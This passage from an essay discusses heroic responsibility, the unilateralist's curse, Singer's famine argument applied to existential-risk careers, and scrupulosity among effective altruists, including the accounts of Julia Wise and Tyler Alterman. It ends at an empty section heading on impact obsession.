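Dixon-Luinenburg returned to the subject in *The Importance of Sidekicks*, published on LessWrong in January 2015. She had never been ambitious and had found it hard to want to be anything but a nurse, which she long considered a failure of rationality. Her view changed after a session at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The instructor asked people to picture themselves 25 years on, having saved the world, and she could not do it. A friend asked whether she might be more like Samwise, the gardener in *The Lord of the Rings* who accompanies the hero, Frodo, and is the reason he succeeds.

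The comparison delighted her, and many people she knew also recognised themselves in it. She argued that the rationalist community's focus on heroes was driving such people away, and she had thought of leaving because of it. People had repeatedly tried to change her, and she felt they were telling her that she was not good enough and owed it to the world to become ambitious. She thought this was unkind and mistaken, because heroes do much better with capable help, which was in short supply. As far as she knew, Nick Bostrom was the only leading figure in the community making a serious effort to find a capable helper.

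Some readers suspected that anyone who wants a supporting role must be insecure. The friend who had suggested Samwise disagreed. She said that Samwise does doubt himself, but that without those doubts he would be even more like Samwise and no more like Frodo.

Yudkowsky replied that he endorsed this way of living, and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus on heroism. "You need a lot of nonheroes per hero," he wrote. He wanted to affirm the value of people in supporting roles but did not know how. He also wondered whether it was his place, since he had not made the same sacrifices, then added that perhaps they were not sacrifices. His apology supports her claim that the community's culture had pressured people, though it does not show how many had left.

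One reader thought the culture developed because its early members were isolated. If only one person in the Shire, Frodo's homeland, cares about destroying the ring, the reader argued, that person needs to be a Frodo, because a Samwise would wait for someone to follow. Once a community exists, a few effective heroes with good support will achieve more than many heroes without it. Dixon-Luinenburg said she wished she could bring rationalists to her intensive care unit, where nurses cooperate even with colleagues they dislike. Another commenter pointed out that a nurse who refused to cooperate would probably lose the job, so the teamwork may be partly due to good management as well as nurses' temperament.

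A supporting role is not necessarily less demanding. Dixon-Luinenburg promised to stand by anyone who earned her loyalty "whatever it takes" and make sure they succeeded, which is close to what Harry demands of Hermione. One commenter feared that self-described heroes would exploit self-described sidekicks. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that she longed to be useful and did not think this unhealthy, but admitted that she was always tempted to do too much, just as she was tempted to accept every overtime shift and end up working 70 hours a week.

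Samwise also has to judge whether Frodo is right. A friend of Dixon-Luinenburg's observed that Samwise is not blindly loyal, because he stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going when Frodo is ruining it. A researcher who devotes herself to helping a more ambitious colleague likewise needs to notice when the colleague is about to do something dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

In a 2016 paper, Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one way well-meaning people can do harm by acting alone. They imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and reveals the discovery at a conference.

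The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take the same step, which would affect everyone, without the others' agreement. Each estimates how good the result would be, and some estimates will be too high. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group.

Suppose that ten people could each release a piece of information, and that releasing it would in fact do harm. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good, and their errors are independent. The chance that a given person holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one of them releases the information is therefore

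1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65 per cent.

Each of the ten people is right nine times out of ten, yet the group will probably release the harmful information, because any one of them can do so alone. Requiring two of them to favour release would cut the chance to about 26 per cent, and requiring a majority of six would cut it to about one in 7,000.

In practice, people's errors are rarely independent. Ten people who read the same forum and trust the same arguments will tend to make the same mistakes. This makes it less likely that at least one of them acts, but it also makes a vote less useful, because they may all vote the wrong way.

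Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position be less willing to act than their own judgment suggests. They might talk to the others first, or defer to the majority. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* warned about determined people with bad goals, but in this example all ten people want to do good, so checking their goals would not prevent the harm.

Harry tells Hermione that someone else being in charge is no excuse for failing to act. In the ten-person case this is dangerous advice, because the other nine people's restraint is evidence that the act is a mistake. But their inaction is not evidence if they have not looked at the problem, or if each assumes that somebody else is dealing with it. E. D. Morel's fellow shipping clerks had not concluded from studying the Congo cargoes that all was well, so he had no reason to defer to their silence.

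The curse is also much weaker when other people can veto or undo an act. On Dixon-Luinenburg's ward, a nurse who suggested a treatment would not be imposing her judgment on anyone, because a doctor and a pharmacist would check it before it reached the patient. If each of the three had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the danger in a harmful treatment, it would reach the patient only once in a thousand times (0.1³).

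Vetoes create the opposite problem, as Bostrom and his co-authors also noted. If three people can each block a good treatment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the patient will miss the treatment 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Harry's advice about planning is useful here, because a nurse who asks again, brings new observations or requests a second opinion can correct a mistaken refusal without losing the protection of vetoes.

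Critics fear that heroic responsibility could justify founding a company to build advanced AI. That decision is closer to the ten-person case, because one founder can begin without the consent of the people whose lives are at risk. The founder who is most optimistic about her own ability to build AI safely is likely to start first. Later founders face a different choice, since they may believe that somebody will build advanced AI whatever they do.

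### Who takes on the whole problem?

By 2026, writers in AI safety were applying the idea to how their own field is organised. In *Path to Victory*, Leong (2026) draws on his experience co-leading a Sydney fellowship for people entering AI safety. He assumes that no central authority will ever divide up the work. He argues that a few people can take heroic responsibility for the whole problem, but many more cannot, or could do so only by sacrificing other things they value. He thinks everyone else should pick one thing they can do well and produce results that others can build on.

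Leong counts himself among the people who cannot take heroic responsibility. He sometimes told himself he could, but now thinks he was fooling himself because the idea is so attractive. "Trying to take on too much responsibility will simply crush you," he warns, and it may harm others too. He would like training programmes to produce some people who can do it, but he worries that a programme devoted to this would push people into taking on more than they can bear. One commenter thought the division between those who can and those who cannot was too sharp, and suggested that people can decide how much of the problem to take on. Leong allows that a person may take heroic responsibility for one part of the problem.

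This plan would have spared Dixon-Luinenburg a good deal of pressure, since it treats a limited role as a sensible choice. It does less about the unilateralist's curse. If only three of the ten people in the earlier example take on the whole problem, the chance that at least one of them does the harmful thing falls from 65 to 27 per cent. But people who volunteer to save the world may be more confident than average. If each of the three has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging the act, the chance that at least one does it is 49 per cent. Leong wants his heroes to have a highly developed understanding of strategy, but under his plan people largely decide for themselves whether they qualify.

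He also points out that a field can fail because everyone wrongly believes somebody has a problem covered. He proposes that people be open about what they have not done and about their possible blind spots. One of the ChatGPT-generated criticisms that Leong includes in *Path to Victory* is that openness is not enough, because people benefit from seeming to have things under control. The suggested remedy is independent reviews and public criteria for when a problem counts as covered. A hospital does much the same when it has a pharmacist check prescriptions instead of relying on doctors to report their own mistakes.

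David Africa (2026), in *Heroism in AI Safety*, describes people who seem to have no such checks. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent 13 years living close to wild bears without an electric fence or bear spray, until one killed him. Africa writes that people in AI safety have taken this kind of warning to heart, and that those who believe they stand in the path of an indifferent predator fall into a pattern he calls heroism. They talk about wartime and say there are no adults in the room. They are intoxicated by belonging to a group of perhaps a thousand people holding back disaster. His example is a researcher working alone at two in the morning on tests for AI models, because "if I miss this, nobody will catch it".

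The researcher may be right that the test depends on her, since an important test can easily fall to one person in a small field. But working through the night is a poor way to make the test reliable. Suppose she normally catches 90 per cent of serious errors and could catch 93 per cent by giving up her evenings. If a colleague who catches only 80 per cent also checked the test, and their oversights were independent, together they would catch 98 per cent, because an error would have to get past both of them (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

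Working nights may also hide the need for that colleague. One reader of Dixon-Luinenburg's essay described organisations that keep running only because somebody keeps rescuing them, so the underlying fault never gets fixed. The researcher could instead tell her manager that nobody else is checking the tests, and keep asking until somebody else is. If the manager refuses, errors may get through while the researcher sleeps, but she did not decide to rely on a single checker.

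## From the drowning child to a duty to prevent extinction

A researcher who is still testing AI models at two in the morning may have reached a sense of duty similar to Harry's through an argument about famine, without ever reading his speech. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries do wrong when they spend money on luxuries if that money could have kept somebody else alive. Getting from this to a duty to spend one's free time working to prevent human extinction takes several more steps.

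### Singer's argument

Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the total aid from all sources was about £65 million. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
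2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money to relief funds, and much of what they would give up matters far less.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong of them to keep it.

Singer expects nearly everyone to accept that starvation is bad. He supports the factual claim about relief funds by pointing out that relief organisations have expert staff where people are starving. Most of the argument therefore depends on the principle about preventing bad things. He illustrates it by imagining that he walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death.

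He also offers a weaker form of the principle, on which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Under this form, a mother who has saved £2,000 for her daughter's music lessons may keep the money if the lessons have some moral significance. Under the strong form she must give it away, because the lessons matter less than the lives that £2,000 could save. She must then keep giving until another pound would cause her family as much suffering as it would relieve, which would leave them about as poor as the refugees.

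Singer thinks the strong form is correct. He included the weak form to show that even a principle almost nobody would deny requires great changes, such as no longer buying clothes just to look well dressed. In a later postscript, he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that people can too easily avoid the weak form's demands, since someone could claim, without being obviously irrational, that fashionable clothes do matter morally.

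Neither form makes an exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help. If several bystanders are watching the child drown, each of them still ought to wade in. Singer and Harry agree on this, but Singer's principle covers only what a person has the power to prevent. Under that principle, a passer-by who does all she can to reach the child and arrives too late has done what she ought, but Harry would not excuse her.

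Most people regard a donation to famine relief as supererogatory (good but not required), so they praise donors without blaming people who don't give. Singer thinks donating is a duty, and that people who buy a new car instead should feel less comfortable about it than they do.

### From famine to extinction

The child in the pond will certainly die without help, and the passer-by can certainly save her. Neither is certain in a career in existential risk, so the argument needs a further claim that small probabilities count in proportion to their size. On this view, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people is worth as much as saving one person for certain.

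People already accept something like this in road safety. If a new barrier lowers each driver's risk of death by one in a million, and ten million drivers use the road, it should save about ten lives. In that case the small chances add up over many drivers, and engineers can later check the accident figures. Extinction, however, will happen once or not at all, so a person who lowers its probability by one in a million almost certainly won't affect whether anybody lives. Critics object that, if the stakes are high enough, this reasoning could justify almost any action with a tiny chance of success. Defenders can answer that a thousand people who each lower the risk by one in a million together lower it by one in a thousand, and that if each person may ignore her own contribution, all of them may.

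Counting future people raises the stakes much further. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers what humanity loses by taking longer to settle other star systems. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people at any one time, so each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still puts reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would forfeit all of that time. He calculates that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He concludes that a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

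Singer's argument does not depend on these numbers, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be very bad on any view. It also does not clearly support using them. Singer starts from the claim that suffering and death are bad, and a person who never exists experiences neither. Counting her absence as a loss requires the further claim that it is bad when good lives fail to begin. Without that claim, Bostrom argues, sudden extinction would cost each of the six billion people alive in 2003 about forty years of life, a loss he compares in scale to poverty and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important, but it would not automatically come before everything else unless some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the distant future themselves.

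Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that even if future people count, leading estimates of the value of work on existential risk are much too high. One mistake he identifies is ignoring the risks humanity will face in later centuries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. Preventing extinction in this century then gains humanity about five centuries on average, counting this one, rather than the ten million centuries in Bostrom's billion-year example. The usual reply is that the danger is temporary and will fall steeply once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. On that view, most of the astronomical value depends on a prediction about the far future that nobody can check.

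The last addition to the argument is to treat hours like money. Singer himself wrote that people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering of the kind that famine causes. Effective altruists adopted similar language. GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Effective altruism* (2013) that the term meant doing as much good as possible "with each dollar and each hour that we have".

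### One life for every ten hours

With these claims in place, a person can work out what her time is worth. Suppose a career of 80,000 hours lowers by one in a million the chance that all eight billion people now alive will die:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

80,000 hours ÷ 8,000 lives = 10 hours per life

This calculation ignores future people, though it assumes a reduction in risk a hundred times larger than the one in Bostrom's billion-year example. On these figures, taking a two-week holiday, or 80 working hours off, means saving eight fewer lives. No holiday is as important as eight lives, so under the strong form of Singer's principle it is wrong to take one. Dwelling on this calculation could be especially bad for someone prone to scrupulosity.

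People in the community do make such estimates. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post, calls a one-in-a-million change in existential risk a "microdoom". In two of its models, one additional career averts 10 and 49 microdooms respectively, which would mean saving a life for every hour of work or every twelve minutes. The post rightly describes the models as extremely naive. The lower figure comes from assuming that existential risk would fall by ten percentage points if the field grew from 350 people to 10,000, and dividing that fall equally among the new recruits.

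*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives an even wider range. Its low estimate is one life saved for a year's work, and its middle estimate is one life every five minutes. At 2,000 working hours a year, the middle estimate is about 24,000 times the low one. The low case gives the whole field a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 per cent, while the middle case gives it a 50 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 5 per cent. Those guesses account for a factor of 250. The rest comes from different guesses about the number of researchers, the years they have, and the years of life at stake.

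In the same year a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to estimate the value of AI safety work using deliberately sceptical assumptions. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* concluded that joining the field would do as much good as giving about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. It assumed a 0.75 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, which the student attributed to a forecasting group. A member of the group then pointed out that its estimate had been 25 per cent. The student could not remember where 0.75 had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions would imply. The correction made AI safety work look more valuable, but it also showed how easily a number with no clear source can end up in a career decision.

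A career spent trying to reduce the risk may even increase it. One commenter on the student's post argued that much past safety research did harm, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Suppose a career has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 1,600, or one life for every fifty hours of work. If the chance of helping is only 45 per cent, the career would be expected to cause 800 deaths, and taking a fortnight off would prevent nearly one of them.

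Even a correct figure for a whole career would not give the value of a particular hour, because dividing by 80,000 produces an average and hours vary enormously in value. Suppose a tenth of a researcher's hours, the ones in which she chooses a good problem or sees why an experiment failed, produce nine-tenths of the value. She would then save a life roughly every 67 minutes during those hours and one every ninety hours during the rest. An extra hour late at night is probably one of the less valuable ones. Averaging across people has the same problem. A commenter on an earlier estimate, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, noted that dividing a field's impact by its size overstates what one more person would add, because a field of 500 probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000.

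Rest also affects the value of later work. The figure of 80,000 hours is based on forty years of ordinary working weeks. Someone who works sixty hours a week and has to give up after ten years works only 30,000 hours, and by her own arithmetic the missing 50,000 would have saved 5,000 lives. Singer allows for this, noting that people who wear themselves out become less effective. But this argument justifies only as much rest as the work requires, so a person who accepts it can still spend the holiday wondering whether ten days would have been enough.

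A forum guide for people in this position, *Altruistic perfectionism, burnout, and moral demandingness*, recommends that they treat altruism as a choice, set limits in advance, and remember that they count as one person too. But counting as one person is little comfort to someone weighing themselves against eight others, so the advice works much better for people who have already stopped trusting such comparisons to tell them what to do.

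The calculation can still be useful for choosing between careers, even if the inputs are poor, because an average over a whole working life suits that decision, but it can't be used to work out what is lost by taking a single evening off.

### Can morality ask this much?

Even if better arithmetic showed the demands to be smaller or harder to measure, they would still be heavy. The demandingness objection is that a moral theory must be mistaken if it requires too much of people. A writer in The New York Review of Books guessed that Singer's principle, taken literally, would require a household earning $123,600 a year, the median for the magazine's subscribers, to give away more than half its income.

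Singer replies that the conclusion may show a fault in our ordinary standards rather than in his argument. He expects most people to fall short because they are partly selfish, but he does not think this shows that they have no duty. A defender's guide, *Peter Singer, Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, puts the burden on critics, who have to believe that it is fine to watch something terrible happen when one could easily prevent it. The philosopher David Sobel adds that an undemanding morality is itself extremely demanding for the people nobody helps, such as a child left to drown so that passers-by can keep their shoes dry.

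Another worry, which Singer traces to Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, is practical: people will ignore a moral code that is too demanding. He thinks a general breakdown in compliance is unlikely, since what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. He also says the worry applies only to what we should require of others, not to what we ourselves ought to do. Someone could therefore be gentle with her colleagues while holding herself to the full standard, and her friends may find it hard to talk her out of this.

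In 1973 Bernard Williams made a deeper objection to utilitarianism, directed at what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. His example is George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would tell George to accept and would find the choice fairly easy. Williams thought this answer left out an essential fact, that George himself would be making the weapons. An AI safety researcher faces a similar choice when a company whose plans frighten her offers her a job.

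Williams connected this with integrity, by which he meant a person's ability to act from the commitments that make her who she is. If George must abandon his deepest convictions whenever other people's actions change which choice has the best results, he becomes little more than a means of producing those results. But Williams did not think that integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should. He objected to treating the number of lives as the only consideration, but this objection does not settle how many deaths a person may allow for the sake of her own project.

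In his postscript, Singer denies that we may give our own interests and purposes extra weight simply because they are ours, since he thinks a moral judgment requires some impartiality. He accepts that things may normally go better if people look after their own lives first, but he regards this as a rule of thumb that the extreme evil of starvation overrides. A defender can add that Singer does not need negative responsibility in full, because leaving a child to drown can be seriously wrong even if pushing her in would be worse. This reply answers George's general complaint about responsibility, but the disagreement about impartiality remains. Williams doubted that a person could view her own life impartially and still have reasons to live it.

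In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) worries about what such a life would be like. She imagines a person who is as morally good as anyone can be. If he spends every spare hour raising money for the hungry, he is not reading novels, learning the oboe or improving his tennis. One version of him finds all his happiness in helping others and seems blind to much of what is worth enjoying. The other would enjoy those things but gives them up out of duty, and Wolf suspects that some fear or self-hatred lies behind his ability to do so. She thinks that moral goodness is one kind of excellence among several, and that people can have good reason not to want as much of it as possible. She does not conclude that morality must be less demanding.

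In *Saints*, Robert Adams (1984) agrees that a life governed entirely by moral considerations sounds dull, but disagrees about why. He points to actual saints, such as Francis of Assisi, who were not dull and do not seem to have spent their time maximising. This defends sainthood better than it defends Singer's principle, which does require something like maximisation. Singer would presumably answer that an interesting character is not worth a stranger's life. Wolf could accept that the stranger matters more from the moral point of view and still deny that a person must always take that point of view. Her position permits somebody to learn the oboe, though that permission may feel inadequate to a person who believes that people will die because of the lessons.

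In the 1990s, Liam Murphy thought the problem was unfairness. In his view, people have to do only what they would have to do if everybody else did their part. Singer had anticipated a version of this argument, in which nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave that much. He replied that this follows only if the others actually give, and that since they will not, a person who gives more will prevent more suffering.

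Murphy's principle would remove almost all of each person's duty to work on existential risk. In one of the microdoom models, the ideal AI safety workforce is 100,000 people, who would work eight billion hours over their full careers. Shared equally among the roughly five billion people of working age, that is 1.6 hours each in a lifetime, or the money to pay someone else to work them, so anyone who has spent an afternoon on the problem would have done their share.

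Murphy's principle has a serious difficulty of its own. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, the principle seems to imply that a person who has pulled one child out has done her part, but most people think she must go back for the other. His complaint still has some force when the task lasts a lifetime, because making up for five billion people takes everything a person has, while pulling out a second child takes another minute. Singer accepts that obligations shrink as others contribute, so on his view too a person owes less as the field grows.

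### Obligation or opportunity

Many effective altruists avoid the language of duty altogether. In GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (August 2013), Karnofsky wrote that critics were wrong to imagine people like him suppressing their passions for the sake of reason. He said that finding neglected problems motivated him, and that starting GiveWell had involved no sacrifice, since the work was more interesting than his old job in finance and the pay cut had barely affected how he lived. He was also unwilling to give up everything else he enjoyed.

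Some readers doubted that others would feel the same. One thought it could sound disingenuous to deny any sacrifice, and another suggested that Karnofsky found the work exciting because he spent his days among people who shared his values. Karnofsky answered that he had felt the same during GiveWell's first full-time year, when the organization consisted of two people in different cities.

Another reader asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up passionate about working in a soup kitchen and no longer very passionate about GiveWell. Karnofsky said the decision would be tough and there was a real chance he would choose the soup kitchen. Singer discussed this answer in a 2015 book, which the EA Forum quotes in its entry on *Excited vs. obligatory altruism*. Singer argued that the choice would be easy if passion were all that mattered, and that it is hard because Karnofsky also has reason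 to do the greater good, whatever he feels like doing.

Singer is right that the answer reveals more than enthusiasm, though a strong reason is not yet an obligation. Karnofsky was describing what moves him, which doesn't affect the argument about the pond. A person may believe she has a duty to help and also enjoy helping, like a father who enjoys reading to his children. The forum entry also gives the reverse case. It presents Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist, as moved by a sense of duty while thinking there is ultimately no reason to be altruistic beyond wanting to be. Williams might have found Karnofsky's position the most interesting, because Karnofsky's personal project is doing the most good. A change in the calculation of what does the most good therefore doesn't pull him away from his commitments as it does George.

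There is little evidence on how many people hold each view. In an informal Facebook poll in 2015, 57 per cent of 68 effective altruists mainly held the obligation view and 43 per cent the opportunity view. The sample was small and self-selected, so the poll does not show which view was more common. Julia Galef, a writer on reasoning, wrote in *Are you motivated by obligation, or opportunity?* that thoughtful groups trying to help the world seemed to her to drift from obligation towards opportunity over time. The drift has not been complete, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has recently defended guilt as a motive.

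The change of language may also make less difference than it seems to. *Moral Obligation and Moral Opportunity*, a post by a writer who favours the newer framing, raises the suspicion that it is the old social pressure with a polite word about personal choice. The writer answers that a group that rewards people for doing more feels very different from one that punishes them for doing less. That is plausible for someone with friends elsewhere, but in a small field where the same people provide a person's job, housemates and reputation, going without their approval can feel a lot like punishment. Nate Soares rejects both framings in *Altruistic motivations*. He thinks that obligations people impose on themselves often do harm, and that calling something an exciting opportunity rings false when lives are at stake.

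The movement's official introductions now present effective altruism as requiring very little. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, anyone who applies the principles is taking part, "no matter how much time or money they want to give". The companion page, *Frequently asked questions and common objections*, says that effective altruism "doesn't tell you what you should do" and does not necessarily hold that people must do everything possible to help others. It adds that sacrifice has no value in itself and that nobody has to neglect their relationships.

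But the introduction also tells readers that about $5,500 can save a child's life and that they could save hundreds of people over a career, and the list of questions recommends one of Singer's books. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. A reader who already believes that she must prevent bad things when doing so takes little sacrifice can add the missing premise herself, whatever the page says about choice.

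The community has a widely accepted stopping point for donations. Many members pledge to give 10 per cent of their income, and they can know when they have done so. People who devote their careers to existential risk have no comparable figure for how many hours to work.

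## Scrupulosity and impact obsession among effective altruists

Most people who accept an unlimited duty still take breaks from it when they get tired or want to see their friends. People with scrupulosity find stopping much harder, and some of them have become effective altruists. The evidence about these effective altruists is mostly testimony, usually written after the worst was over, and a handful of surveys.

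### Obsession, compulsion and reassurance

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which often includes scrupulosity, affects 1 to 3 per cent of people at some point in their lives, according to *Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder with a Religious Focus*. An obsession is an unwanted thought, image or urge that keeps returning. A compulsion is a physical or mental act the person performs to relieve the anxiety the obsession causes. Ferreira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *The forbidden fruit*, note that scrupulosity can resemble other kinds of OCD, but that the feared consequence is religious or moral. For example, someone with scrupulosity might repeatedly reread her emails for anything untrue because she fears being a liar, much as someone with another kind of OCD might repeatedly check the stove because she fears a fire.

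In its religious form, scrupulosity can involve compulsive prayer or confession, constant moral self-monitoring and an inability to feel forgiven, according to *Between moral judgment and randomness* (2026). Holly Elmore, an effective altruist who later led the campaign group PauseAI US, gave secular examples in a five-minute talk to other effective altruists. One person cannot stop thinking about animals dying on factory farms, and keeps looking for ways to make an already vegan diet completely free of cruelty. Another feels that she does not deserve her money and devotes herself to spending as little as possible. One of Elmore's own compulsions was doubting herself. Scientists and rationalists admire people who admit they may be wrong, so she got credit for doubting herself even when she had no particular reason to.

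A compulsion brings relief, which makes the person more likely to repeat it when the thought returns. They also never find out whether the anxiety would have faded without it. Reassurance from others has the same effect. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether it was selfish to buy a coat. The friend says no, and she feels better for an hour. Then she remembers that the coat cost more than she had admitted, wonders whether the friend's answer still counts, and asks again. *From Doubt to Direction* (2025) warns that members of religious communities who know little about OCD may interfere with treatment by offering such reassurance. People on an internet forum who are always willing to discuss whether a holiday is justified could easily do the same.

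*Deontological Guilt Differentially Affects Moral Behaviour* (2026) reports that people with OCD seem particularly sensitive to guilt over breaking moral rules, and that fear of guilt may keep the cycle going.

The standard treatment is exposure with response prevention, in which the patient deliberately does something that sets off the fear and then does not perform the compulsion. The woman with the coat might buy something she doesn't need and keep it, without asking anyone about it or working out what else the money could have paid for. Her anxiety will rise at first, but it usually falls if she does nothing to relieve it, and after enough repetitions the purchase no longer frightens her. A therapist cannot promise her that nobody died because she spent the money, but the treatment does not require this, because she is learning to live without being certain.

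Many therapists avoid the method because it makes them uncomfortable. According to *From Doubt to Direction*, those treating scrupulous patients also have trouble telling a sincere religious belief from a compulsion, and worry about giving offence. Effective altruists have met a secular version of this problem. In *2021 EA mental health survey results*, six people said they had trouble finding therapists they could trust or who accepted their values, and some of them had heard that wanting to do as much good as possible was pathological.

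A person's moral beliefs are a poor guide to whether she is scrupulous or just conscientious, since two people may accept Singer's argument and give away half their income when only one of them is scrupulous. Elmore points out that scrupulosity is a disorder only if it causes distress and interferes with a person's life. The purpose of an action also helps to distinguish scrupulosity from conscientiousness. A researcher who rechecks a safety test because the first check found an error is being careful. If he checks it a ninth time, after eight clean results, because he cannot bear the feeling that he has missed something, he is trying to relieve that feeling. Elmore thinks that effective altruists sometimes try to resolve their feelings by working on whatever outside problem they find most comfortable.

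### Julia Wise and the toffee apple

Julia Wise, a Boston social worker and one of the earliest effective altruists, decided long before the movement had a name that she was not entitled to care more about herself than about anyone else. She gave away as much of her salary as she could. In "Strangers Drowning" (2015), a book about people who go to extremes to help others, the journalist Larissa MacFarquhar describes Wise crying over a toffee apple that her boyfriend, Jeff Kaufman, had bought her, because the money could have gone towards a mosquito net for a child.

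The couple dealt with this by budgeting in advance how much to donate and how much to keep, so Wise could spend her allowance without weighing each purchase against a life. The budget worked partly like response prevention, because it gave her a reason not to repeat the calculation in every shop. They could still debate how much to give, but only when they set the budget.

Wise had always wanted children, but decided against having them because the money they would cost could help other people's children. In her 2013 blog post "Cheerfully", she recalls that the decision made her bitter and ill, and that she came to see the rest of her life as an obligation. She and Kaufman changed their minds and set aside enough to raise a child. She recommends experimenting with giving things up for other people, and stopping when a sacrifice makes you bitter. They later had children and continued to donate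 a large share of their income.

Her rule does not need a theory of how much morality can demand, so it can help someone who has repeatedly failed to convince herself that those demands have a limit. But she must notice when she is bitter and treat the feeling as a good enough reason to stop. People who have spent years overruling what they want may no longer be able to do either. Elmore advises scrupulous people to check in regularly with their selfish desires, and regards trouble finding any as an early warning sign.

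### Tyler Alterman's collapse and recovery

Tyler Alterman would have failed that check for several years, which he described in a 2022 EA Forum essay entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. He had been living happily in New York, composing songs for friends and dancing until morning, when he came across Singer's work in 2013. An article that proposed dead children as a unit of currency, at about $800 each, won him over. He had little money but was good at raising it. He reckoned that he could raise $800 in the time it took to watch a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer.

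He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, and helped start several of the movement's projects, including its conference, EA Global. He stopped making art and phoning his mother, and gave up his hope of becoming a father. He got to know people only for their money, talent or connections, and sometimes misled them if he thought it would serve the greater good. He also wrote to the article's author to ask for a sequel about wasted time. The author declined, and told him that nobody can do only effective things all the time without going crazy.

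After a couple of years Alterman ran out of energy. A friend of Elon Musk's told him that even Musk made time for fun, so he allowed himself films, poetry and a girlfriend to keep himself working. It did not help, because he spent each activity impatient for it to refresh him. While dancing to drums beside a lake in Oakland, he wondered how to dance usefully. From 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying on a mattress, and he came to want to die.

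He tried therapy, antidepressants, exercise and most of the other usual remedies. He writes that the prospect of recovery was itself a problem, because once he could work again he would have to, and he had come to think of that as being destroyed. Trying to help such a person by promising to restore his productivity would have made the prospect of recovery worse.

He says that he found a reason to live by asking where his obligation came from. He did not believe that it came from a god or from physics. He then imagined Singer's pond again, but this time the universe had declared him good whether or not he helped. He found that he still wanted to save the child, as did 96 per cent of the 697 people who answered a similar question he posted on Twitter. He decided that he had been using obligation as a whip to make himself do something he already wanted to do, and that his wish to help could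 be one among others, such as his wishes for love and music.

The pond is an easy case, though, because a rescue takes a minute and nearly everyone wants to make it. Alterman was tormented by the thought that he must give up films for years to save children he would never meet, and he had conflicting wishes about doing that. The absence of a punisher also doesn't refute Singer's argument, which doesn't rely on anyone being punished for ignoring it. But the exercise did give Alterman evidence that he would go on caring about other people if he stopped threatening to think of himself as bad. He had been afraid to find out whether he would.

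One LessWrong reader thought the effects on Alterman were severe enough to meet the dictionary definition of a pathology, and that he had been wrong to dismiss the therapists who said so. That may well be right about his condition, but he did not recover by giving up the goal. He tried to and could not, and he still wanted to help on a large scale when he was well. By then he had also spent about three years away from the work, so the philosophy may have helped him less than he thinks.

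Alterman had prided himself on how much he gave up. "Pain is not the unit of Effort", a 2020 LessWrong post by a user called alkjash, is about people who judge how hard they are trying by how much it hurts. If one programmer finds a fault in an hour with a good tool and another searches for it by eye until three in the morning, only the second has really tried by this measure. If she judges herself this way, she has no reason to look for the tool, and she can tell that she has done enough only by feeling terrible.

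The post offers two corrections: if something hurts, you are probably doing it wrong, and if you are not happy, you are not trying your best. The reason given for the second is that happiness gives people energy and makes others like them. But this second correction could easily backfire on a scrupulous reader, who may also start to feel guilty about being unhappy.

### Althaus and Tur on impact obsession

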